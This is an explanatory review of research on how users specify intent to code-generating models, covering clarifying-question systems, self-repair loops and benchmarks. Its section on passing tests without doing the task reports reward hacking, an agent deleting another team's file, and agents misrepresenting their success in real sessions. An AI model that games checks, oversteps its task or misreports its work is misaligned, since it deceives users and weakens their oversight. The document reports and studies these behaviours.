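As models improve, fewer programs fail, but a failure becomes weaker evidence that the code is wrong. Dan and colleagues report the same pattern in SWE-Bench Pro, where faulty tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures. A failed test is usually a good reason to look for a mistake in the code or the prompt when the model is weak, but with a strong model it makes sense to check first whether the test requires something nobody asked for.

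## What changes when the system asks the user which behaviour is right?

Someone with a new idea for a program often has no tests and has to judge the generated code by reading it, which beginners find hard. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five functions written by the model Code Llama to each of 32 students who had completed one programming course. Each function came with a description by one of Nguyen and colleagues' students, and half of the functions were wrong. The students first used the description to predict what the function should return for three inputs. Then they read the code and predicted what it would actually return. They got all three predictions right 59% of the time for the descriptions but only 32.5% for the code.

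In one task, the function should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. One of the faulty versions works like this:

```python
def reverseWords(words):
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    words.sort()
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    return words
```

For `['cat', 'dog']`, the right answer is `['god', 'tac']`, but the last step reverses the words again and the function returns `['dog', 'cat']`. A student who assumes the code is correct will predict `['god', 'tac']`. At least once, 29 of the 32 students gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. One such mistake in 15 predictions was enough to count a student among the 29, but the researchers had warned the students that the code might contain bugs. They suspect automation bias, a tendency to trust what an automated system produces. Many students also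 saw Python features they had not learned, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a word.

All 32 students said the example inputs and outputs helped them. TiCoder, the system built by Fakhoury and colleagues, asks users about such examples before they choose any code.

### From disagreement to a question

HumanEval's task about the common elements of two lists says that the result should be sorted and contain no duplicates. A user might type only "Find the shared elements from two lists", an example from Lahiri. TiCoder would handle this request as follows:

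1. A model writes many candidate functions and many possible tests, each with an input and a guess at the right output.
2. The system runs every test on every candidate.
3. It chooses the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the output is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or undefined. "Undefined" means that the function isn't meant to handle that input.
5. After a yes, the system discards the candidates that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it keeps them all.
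6. The system repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a limit on questions or runs out of tests. It then lists the remaining candidates, starting with those that pass the most tests.

To choose a test, the system counts the candidates that pass and those that fail, and divides the smaller number by the larger. Suppose six of ten candidates keep duplicates and the other four return each shared element once.

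| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common([1,2,3], [2,3,4]) == [2,3]` | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| `common([1,2,2], [2,2,3]) == [2,2]` | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

The system therefore asks about the test with two 2s. If the user says no, it discards the six candidates that keep duplicates. The other four may still differ in whether they sort the result, which would lead to another question. But if all four sort it, the system won't ask about order, because the candidates agree, even if the user wanted to keep the order of the first list.

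Answering "no" removes only the programs that returned `[2,2]`, so a faulty program that returned an empty list would remain. In a second version of TiCoder, the user can also type the correct output, `[2]`, which removes that program too.

Some questions don't eliminate any candidates. For one MBPP task, the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so it came to 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution also crashed on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and all 80 candidates remained.

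### Fifteen programmers and a perfect user

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities, though Lahiri describes all 15 as professional developers. Each participant did three tasks, one without TiCoder and one with each of its two versions. Without TiCoder, they saw five programs, only one of which was correct. With it, they first answered questions about two tests and then usually chose from the three or four programs that were left.

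| | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Accept or reject an output | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the smaller improvement to 64% was not. Both versions significantly reduced mental load, while the differences in time could have been due to chance. Each percentage is based on only about 15 judgements. Having fewer programs to choose from also helped, since a random guess would be right one time in five without TiCoder and one time in three or four with it, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gain.

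Typing the output gave people more chances to make a mistake. One function had to find the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. That answer made TiCoder discard every program that returned 0, including the correct one. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. In another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them, but those mistakes may have been easier to see.

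The participants worked from a clear description, and the interviewer answered their questions about it. The study therefore shows that examples can help people check code against an intent they already understand, but not whether the questions help people decide what they want. Participants also could not edit the prompt, so the study did not test whether they would write a fuller one next time.

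In the second evaluation, Fakhoury and colleagues ran TiCoder on MBPP and HumanEval with no human participants, only a simulated user that answered every question by running the reference solution. They report that pass@1 rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five questions in the version where the user supplies correct outputs.

This average is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. The paper also gives it as 45.73 points, but its results for seven models average 33.5 points. The text mentions only four models, and the four non-chat models average about 44 points, so the published average may leave out the chat models. The two GPT-4 models gained between 16 and 22 points. Most of the benefit came from the first question, which raised GPT-4-turbo's HumanEval score from 62.6% to 82.2%. Four more questions raised it only to 83.8%.

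Fakhoury and colleagues call the simulated result an upper bound on what TiCoder could achieve with real users on these benchmarks. The simulated user never misreads an example, gets tired or changes its mind, and it can calculate any output instantly, while a person might struggle to work out the 100th prime number. The largest simulated gains came from the version that asks for outputs, where the human participants made more mistakes.

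TiCoder also chose from 100 programs per problem, so it could use the user's answer to find a good program the model had already written. With GPT-4-32k on HumanEval, it scored 76.1% after one accept-or-reject question. When the researchers instead put all the grading tests in the prompt and took a single program, the score was 70.4%. The model could still write code that failed the tests in its prompt, whereas TiCoder ran its chosen test on every candidate.

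### Questions in ordinary language

An accepted test shows the correct behaviour for only one input, while an answer such as "leave out duplicates" applies to every list. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks users for such answers. It generates several programs and groups them by their outputs. If there is more than one group, a model compares a program from each and writes questions about the differences, such as whether to sort a list in ascending or descending order. The system adds the questions and answers to the docstring, and the model writes a new program.

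On a checked version of MBPP, this system asked questions about 140 of the 427 tasks. Ten people answered them, and GPT-4's pass@1 over all the tasks rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But the participants saw the unit tests that graded the code and could work out the missing requirements from the expected outputs, so the gain may be smaller when people answer from their own intentions. The system also does not turn the answers into tests, so the final program may not follow them.

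Looking for disagreement between programs fails when they all rest on the same wrong assumption. If they all return 7.5 as the maximum of 3, 7.5 and "milk", ClarifyGPT will treat the request as clear and ask nothing. TiCoder could still show the user a test with the answer 7.5, but if the user rejected it, no candidate programs would be left.

A model can also detect that a request is unclear without comparing programs. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) tested this by making HumanEval problems ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The models still wrote code in more than 60% of their responses, and their pass@1 typically fell by 35% to 52%. An agent based on ChatGPT 3.5 and designed to ask for clarification increased the rate of asking questions by 59 percentage points, but increased the rate of good questions by only five points.

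### Do coding agents notice what is missing?

An agent that asks about everything is also a nuisance, so a fair test must include requests that need no clarification. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to reduce the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to vague summaries. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary and could ask a simulated user for details.

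When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly decided whether to ask in 74% of cases but failed to ask about 44% of the vague issues. When they strongly encouraged questions, its accuracy rose to 89%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. With strong encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93% of the complete issues as well as nearly all the vague ones. Qwen and Llama were each right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking helped agents that could use the answers. When the researchers required Claude Sonnet 4 to ask about the vague issues, it solved 89% as many as it did with the full text.

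Models have more trouble when a problem is missing several details. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 contest problems. The best model asked the right question in 30% of the problems missing one detail. When two were missing, the best model found both only 8% of the time, and when three were missing, the models almost never found them all. GPT-5 wrote the best code in the study but asked only 0.7 questions per problem on average. Extended reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly less likely to ask. A model doesn't need to ask about a detail it guesses correctly, but the models often guessed wrong. Even when they could ask, their pass@1 was 8 to 20 points lower than with the complete problems.

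Some gaps appear only after the work has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) placed three to five gaps or contradictions in each task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could inspect the data, but only 11% from the request alone. A system that asks all its questions before looking at the data would miss most of them.

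With three attempts per software task, the four agents solved 67% to 85% of the tasks when given full information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to decide whether to ask. The benchmark is severe because an agent must resolve every gap in its information to pass, and the agents found only 24% to 36% of the gaps. If an agent had an independent 36% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in fewer than 2% of attempts. After training that rewarded relevant questions, a model with 32 billion parameters learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks.

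Stronger agents do much better when told to clarify the requirements first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, with no set limit, then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks, the highest score among nine models. For two smaller models, the researchers also measured how much the client's answers contributed.

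| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request plus the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The questions recovered 62% of the difference for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Models sometimes misunderstood the answers they received. In a separate comprehension test, the nine models answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

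These clients were unusually helpful because they had the complete requirements and another model checked their replies before the agent saw them. The instructions told the agents to ask about important details, so *SWE-Clar* does not show whether GPT-6 Astra would have found the gaps without that instruction. The earlier results suggest that users should explicitly invite coding agents to ask questions, though some models may still not ask.

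### Should the answers become a specification?

The system can keep a user's answers. Lahiri proposes "intent formalization", translating what a person wants into specifications that software can check. These can be individual tests, general rules about a function's results, or specifications complete enough for a tool to prove the code meets them.

The strongest argument for asking the user is that the answers can be saved as tests and used after the conversation ends. If an agent rewrites the function a month later, those tests can reveal that its behaviour has changed. The user doesn't have to write them, either. In the first evaluation of TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) found that the simulated user approved a test for 87% of MBPP tasks, after an average of 1.7 questions.

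However, TiCoder does not save every answer the user gives. It returns the tests the user approved and any outputs the user supplied. In the shared-elements example, the user settled the question by answering "no". The accept-or-reject version uses that answer to choose a program but does not return it as a test, so a later edit could bring the duplicates back without failing any saved test. If the user had typed `[2]`, TiCoder would have returned a test that catches this.

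A general rule covers more inputs, but it can be harder to judge. Lahiri discusses a specification for the shared-elements task that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The original is in Dafny, a language designed for proving programs correct, but its two rules would look like this in Python:

```python
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

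Every element of the result must be in both lists, and no element may appear twice. A function that always returns an empty list follows both rules, so the specification also needs to require that the result include every shared element.

Software can find this kind of omission by changing the output of an example with a known answer. For the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the right result is `[2]`. Replacing it with an empty list breaks neither rule, so the specification is too weak. This resembles mutation testing, except that it changes the outputs instead of the code. The method still needs correct examples, and only the user can confirm that they match the intent.

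Incomplete specifications can still be useful. Lahiri cites a study in which rules written by language models caught one in eight real bugs from a collection of large Java projects. But most of the evidence for intent formalization comes from small benchmark functions. Generating many versions of a large program to find where their behaviour differs would take a lot of computation.

People can also approve the wrong behaviour. Half of the TiCoder participants who had to supply an output for the input 1, 2, 4, 6 gave the wrong one, and a test saved with that output would reject correct code. An option to skip a question would help people who are unsure, but not those who are confidently wrong.

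People also can't answer questions the system never asks. A shop owner would know that bread is exempt from sales tax, but if every candidate for `total_bill` taxes all the items, the candidates won't disagree about whether to tax bread, so the system won't ask about it.

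## What must the user still specify when the model reads the test failures itself?

A coding agent that can run the tests does not need the user to interpret a failure. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a program from the prompt.
2. Software runs the tests and stops if they all pass.
3. If a test fails, the software sends the model the error message, or the input with the expected and actual results.
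4. The model revises the program, and the software runs the tests again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this, in which the model could also explain its code before revising it. One task was to translate into Python a C++ function that counts the zeros at the end of a factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to a given number. The factorial of 9 is 362,880, so the answer for 9 is 1. The C++ code divides 9 by 5 and gets 1, because C++ drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. The model copied the division as `n / i`, which keeps the fraction in Python, so the function returned 1.8. After reading the failed test, the model changed `/` to `//`, which drops the fraction.

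The C++ code already determined what the function should return, so this test only exposed a mistake. In the grocery bill example, the failed test also contained a requirement missing from the prompt. An agent can treat both cases alike and change the code until the results match. The pass rate rises either way, but in the second case the person who wrote the test supplied part of the specification.

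The method improved accuracy by up to 12% on two sets of tasks with unit tests. On a set of database queries without tests, where the model had to rely on its own explanations, the gain was 2% to 3%. Most successful repairs took no more than three rounds.

### Repairs and fresh attempts

Each repair requires another run of the model, and a fresh attempt without feedback might have passed by luck. A fair test therefore compares repairs with the same number of programs generated from scratch.

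*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing fresh ones instead, and found that the gains from repair were often small. On APPS, GPT-4 did best when it started with many different programs. Writing ten programs and repairing each failure once gave a success rate 1.05 times that of writing 20 fresh ones. Writing two and trying ten repairs of each failure gave 0.97 times the rate of writing 22 fresh ones.

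GPT-4 often had trouble working out what was wrong. In a small follow-up, human programmers explained the faults instead, and the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

Newer models are better at repair, but not every study compares repair with fresh attempts. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 up to ten rounds on 32 programming problems from the website LeetCode. DeepSeek-R1 solved 0% with a single attempt, but it solved 68.8% within ten rounds in a trial to choose the settings for the main experiment.

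The feedback probably accounts for only part of that increase. The researchers had chosen the 32 problems because models often failed them, so some fresh attempts would have passed too, and they did not test ten fresh attempts. They also recorded how often the next program passed more tests than the one before:

| Fault | Cases | Next program passed more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Java code did not compile | 17 | 88% |
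| Python code crashed | 29 | 83% |
| Java code crashed | 17 | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 1,184 | 34% |
| Too slow | 230 | 20% |

Zhang and Kothari conclude that crashes are easy to repair, which was true in Python but not in Java. However, one model produced ten of the 17 Java crashes and repaired none. Wrong answers were much more common than crashes. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on 56% of the wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other two models.

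An improved program could still be wrong. On one problem, o4-mini's first program returned 122 when the test expected 118. Its second program got that case right but returned 144 on another test that expected 90, and its third passed every test. On a different problem, DeepSeek-R1 received feedback ten times that its program was too slow. It had the requirement but never produced a program fast enough to meet it.

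### What the failure message adds

Yen and colleagues compared feedback with fresh attempts. Their measure, Seq@K, is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure, whereas pass@k uses independent attempts. The table shows the results for five attempts on 40 tasks from HumanEval Pro, where the second function in each task builds on the first.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown failed tests |
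|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

In the last column, the model saw up to two failed tests after each attempt, including the function call, the expected result and the actual result.

Sonnet gained 26 points just from being told that its code had failed. Without that information, it may have made the same wrong assumption in every attempt. If a request has only two sensible interpretations, knowing that one is wrong is enough to identify the other. The same message did not help Qwen. Across both sets of coding tasks in the study, 48% of Qwen's revisions were exact copies of the program that had just failed, while Sonnet and Gemini never resubmitted the same program.

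A model's performance on fresh attempts without feedback was a poor guide to how well it would use feedback. The best and worst models were 10.8 points apart without feedback and 51.7 points apart when they could see failed tests. Someone choosing a model for an agent should therefore test it with the kind of feedback it will receive.

### Repairing the code or learning the requirement

Sonnet's rise from 61.7% to 97.5% could reflect better repair, but the failed tests also revealed part of what the researchers were grading. Without feedback, Sonnet had failed 64% of the tasks five times in a row. Random slips would rarely cause so many repeated failures on short functions, so either Sonnet consistently misread these prompts or the prompts left out something the tests required. Yen and colleagues had removed tasks whose tests call a function the prompt never names, like the one with `any_account_below_zero`,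 but they note that other defects may remain.

Another of their experiments, outside programming, gives clearer evidence that knowing the grading criteria matters. Five models each answered 30 requests that required specialist knowledge, and a critic model commented on their failed answers. The researchers then counted how many requirements each model missed in its first answer but met in its best later one.

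| What the model received | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
| Only that the answer had failed | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

The comments helped only when the critic knew the criteria. A failed unit test gives a coding agent similar information, because the test's expected result comes from someone who knows what the code should do.

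Hidden tests can help to separate repair from this kind of disclosure, provided that researchers know where each requirement appears. Suppose the prompt for `total_bill` mentions tax but not rounding, and the agent can see the test that expects 15.44. The shop also takes 5% off bills over 100, which neither the prompt nor the visible tests mention. If the first program fails the hidden tests below and a later one passes them, each pass has a different explanation:

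| Hidden test | Where the requirement appears | Likely reason for the later pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two cartons of milk at 1.50, with 50% tax, cost 4.50 | The prompt | The model repaired a mistake |
| One egg at 0.99, with 7% tax, costs 1.06 | A visible test | The model learned from the test that it should round |
| Goods worth 200, without tax, cost 190 | Nowhere | The model guessed the discount or had seen the answer |

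A program with the answer 15.44 written into it, or one that cut off the extra digits, would pass the visible test and fail the one about the egg.

Chen, Lin and colleagues separated the tests in this way on MBPP, showing the model one test per problem and hiding two. The other repair experiments used the same tests for feedback and grading. Their scores measure how often the loop ends in a pass, but not how often the final program would work on new cases.

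Failures can also be the model's main source of information about a task. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, described 172 functions to six models using only function signatures and examples. In one illustration, the function should check whether the third number is the sum of the first two, and the model first sees these examples:

| Numbers | Result |
|---|---|
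| 1, 2, 3 | true |
| 10, 5, 2 | false |
| 5, 2, 3 | false |

A function that checks whether the numbers are in increasing order also fits the examples. If the model writes that function, the software looks for inputs where the function gives the wrong answer, such as 2, 3, 4, which should be false, and 1, 1, 2, which should be true. The software adds these examples to the prompt and asks for a new program. To succeed, a program must match a hidden reference solution, so memorising the examples is not enough.

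The models scored more than 60% lower than with written descriptions, and for some models over 95% of the successes came in the first round. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models made poor use of later examples. But their procedure contributed to this result, because it ended an attempt as soon as a program contradicted any example already given, so a model that misread a new example could not correct the mistake.

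The models were also small, with GPT-4o mini the strongest, and today's agents would probably do better. But adding even an imprecise, fragmentary description to the examples greatly improved the results. A few words about a function's purpose can rule out many wrong interpretations that examples would have to eliminate one at a time.

### Requirements that arrive later

Tests can cover only what someone has already decided they want, and people often decide that as they go along. *SR-Eval* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that imitates this with 443 tasks in Python and Java. Each task has two to five rounds, and each round adds or changes a requirement. The researchers checked that every new set of tests rejected the previous round's correct solution, so a model could not pass by leaving correct code unchanged. The models saw the new requirements but no test results.

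The best of 11 models met every requirement in 22.67% of single-function tasks in Java and 20.42% in Python. For code inside larger projects, the best results were 20.00% in Java and 6.74% in Python. This measure is strict because one failed round fails the whole task. A model with an independent 56% chance of passing each of four rounds would complete about 10% of tasks.

Early mistakes caused some of the later failures. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier code with a correct version before each new request, the best average success rate per round on single Python functions rose from 53.24% to 66.94%. An agent that tested its work after every request might catch some of these mistakes before building on them. But about a third of the rounds still failed when the model started from correct code, so the new requirements were also difficult on their own.

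The researchers also varied how much of the conversation the model received. On the Java functions, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode completed 19.8% of tasks with the full conversation, 20.4% with only the latest code and the new request, and 15.7% with all the requests but none of the earlier code. The largest difference is eight tasks out of 172, which is weak evidence for any one approach. The models date from 2025, and current ones may handle changing requests better.

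### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model can also pass tests in a way the user would reject. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, in experiments with six leading models, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

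Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

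The scenarios behind these percentages cover other kinds of work too, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on unit tests. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of build files, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. A person asking a colleague for help might not think to forbid this, but with an agent it is safer to state what must stay unchanged as well as what the result should be.

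Cheating also occurs in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions. A user who reads only the agent's final report would miss these cases. Tests that the agent cannot see or change are a more independent check, though they can be wrong or incomplete where the person who wrote them misunderstood the task.

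### What developers tell their agents

Developers can state requirements in the request itself or in a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. For the grocery program, the file might say that bread is exempt from sales tax and that the program should round only the final total. They can also write acceptance tests, which check whether the finished software does what the user asked for. One for the exemption might be:

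```python
assert total_bill([['bread', 1, 3.5]], 0.07) == 3.5
```

The agent can run the test, but the test doesn't show why the tax is missing. An agent could conclude that the shop doesn't tax purchases under five dollars. The sentence in the file rules this out, and the test checks that the agent followed it.

Research suggests that developers make many corrections to AI-generated code by hand instead of prompting for them. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nam and colleagues of about 1,000 developers at Google. After accepting an AI edit, the developers changed the code by hand 62% of the time and wrote another prompt 12% of the time. The paper also cites an analysis of 18,000 agent sessions by Baumann and colleagues. Developers left the coding to the agent in 41% of the sessions, shared it in 34%, and wrote all the code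 themselves in 25%. Developers kept 44% of the code that agents wrote.

Liang and colleagues followed 1,141 developers who used AI to complete code as they typed. In 56% of the recorded edits, the developer changed what the code did. Another 14% improved its quality, and 10% adjusted details such as names and values. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes.

Many of these edits may correct something the developer failed to specify, but some add features the developer thought of only after seeing the code. The tool also completed code from the surrounding file, so the developers may not have written a description at all. People who give an agent a whole task may make different corrections.

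Editing code by hand is often the quickest way to fix a small fault, but it doesn't change the request or the standing instructions, so the fault can return if an agent later rewrites the function. Adding a test for the corrected behavior guards against this, as do the tests that users approve in TiCoder.

### Do users still notice what they left out?

If an agent had fixed the rounding in the grocery bill, the student might have left rounding out of the next prompt too. People may learn less about what they leave out of their prompts when an agent deals with the failures.

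It is an open question whether users learn less about what to specify when the model reads the test failures itself. The repair experiments measured the models' code, not users' next prompts. Liang and colleagues recorded how developers changed code, but not whether they later gave fuller instructions. Any loss could also be small, since the students in Nguyen and colleagues' study saw every failure and still showed no measurable improvement within a session.

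An agent could make omissions easier to notice by listing the requirements it took from the tests. For the grocery bill, it might report that it rounded the total because a test expected 15.44. The user could then say whether the shop really rounds its bills or cuts off the extra digits. Researchers could also test whether the list affects how people write later prompts. They could give it to one group of users and only the finished code to another, then compare the first prompts both groups write for new tasks.
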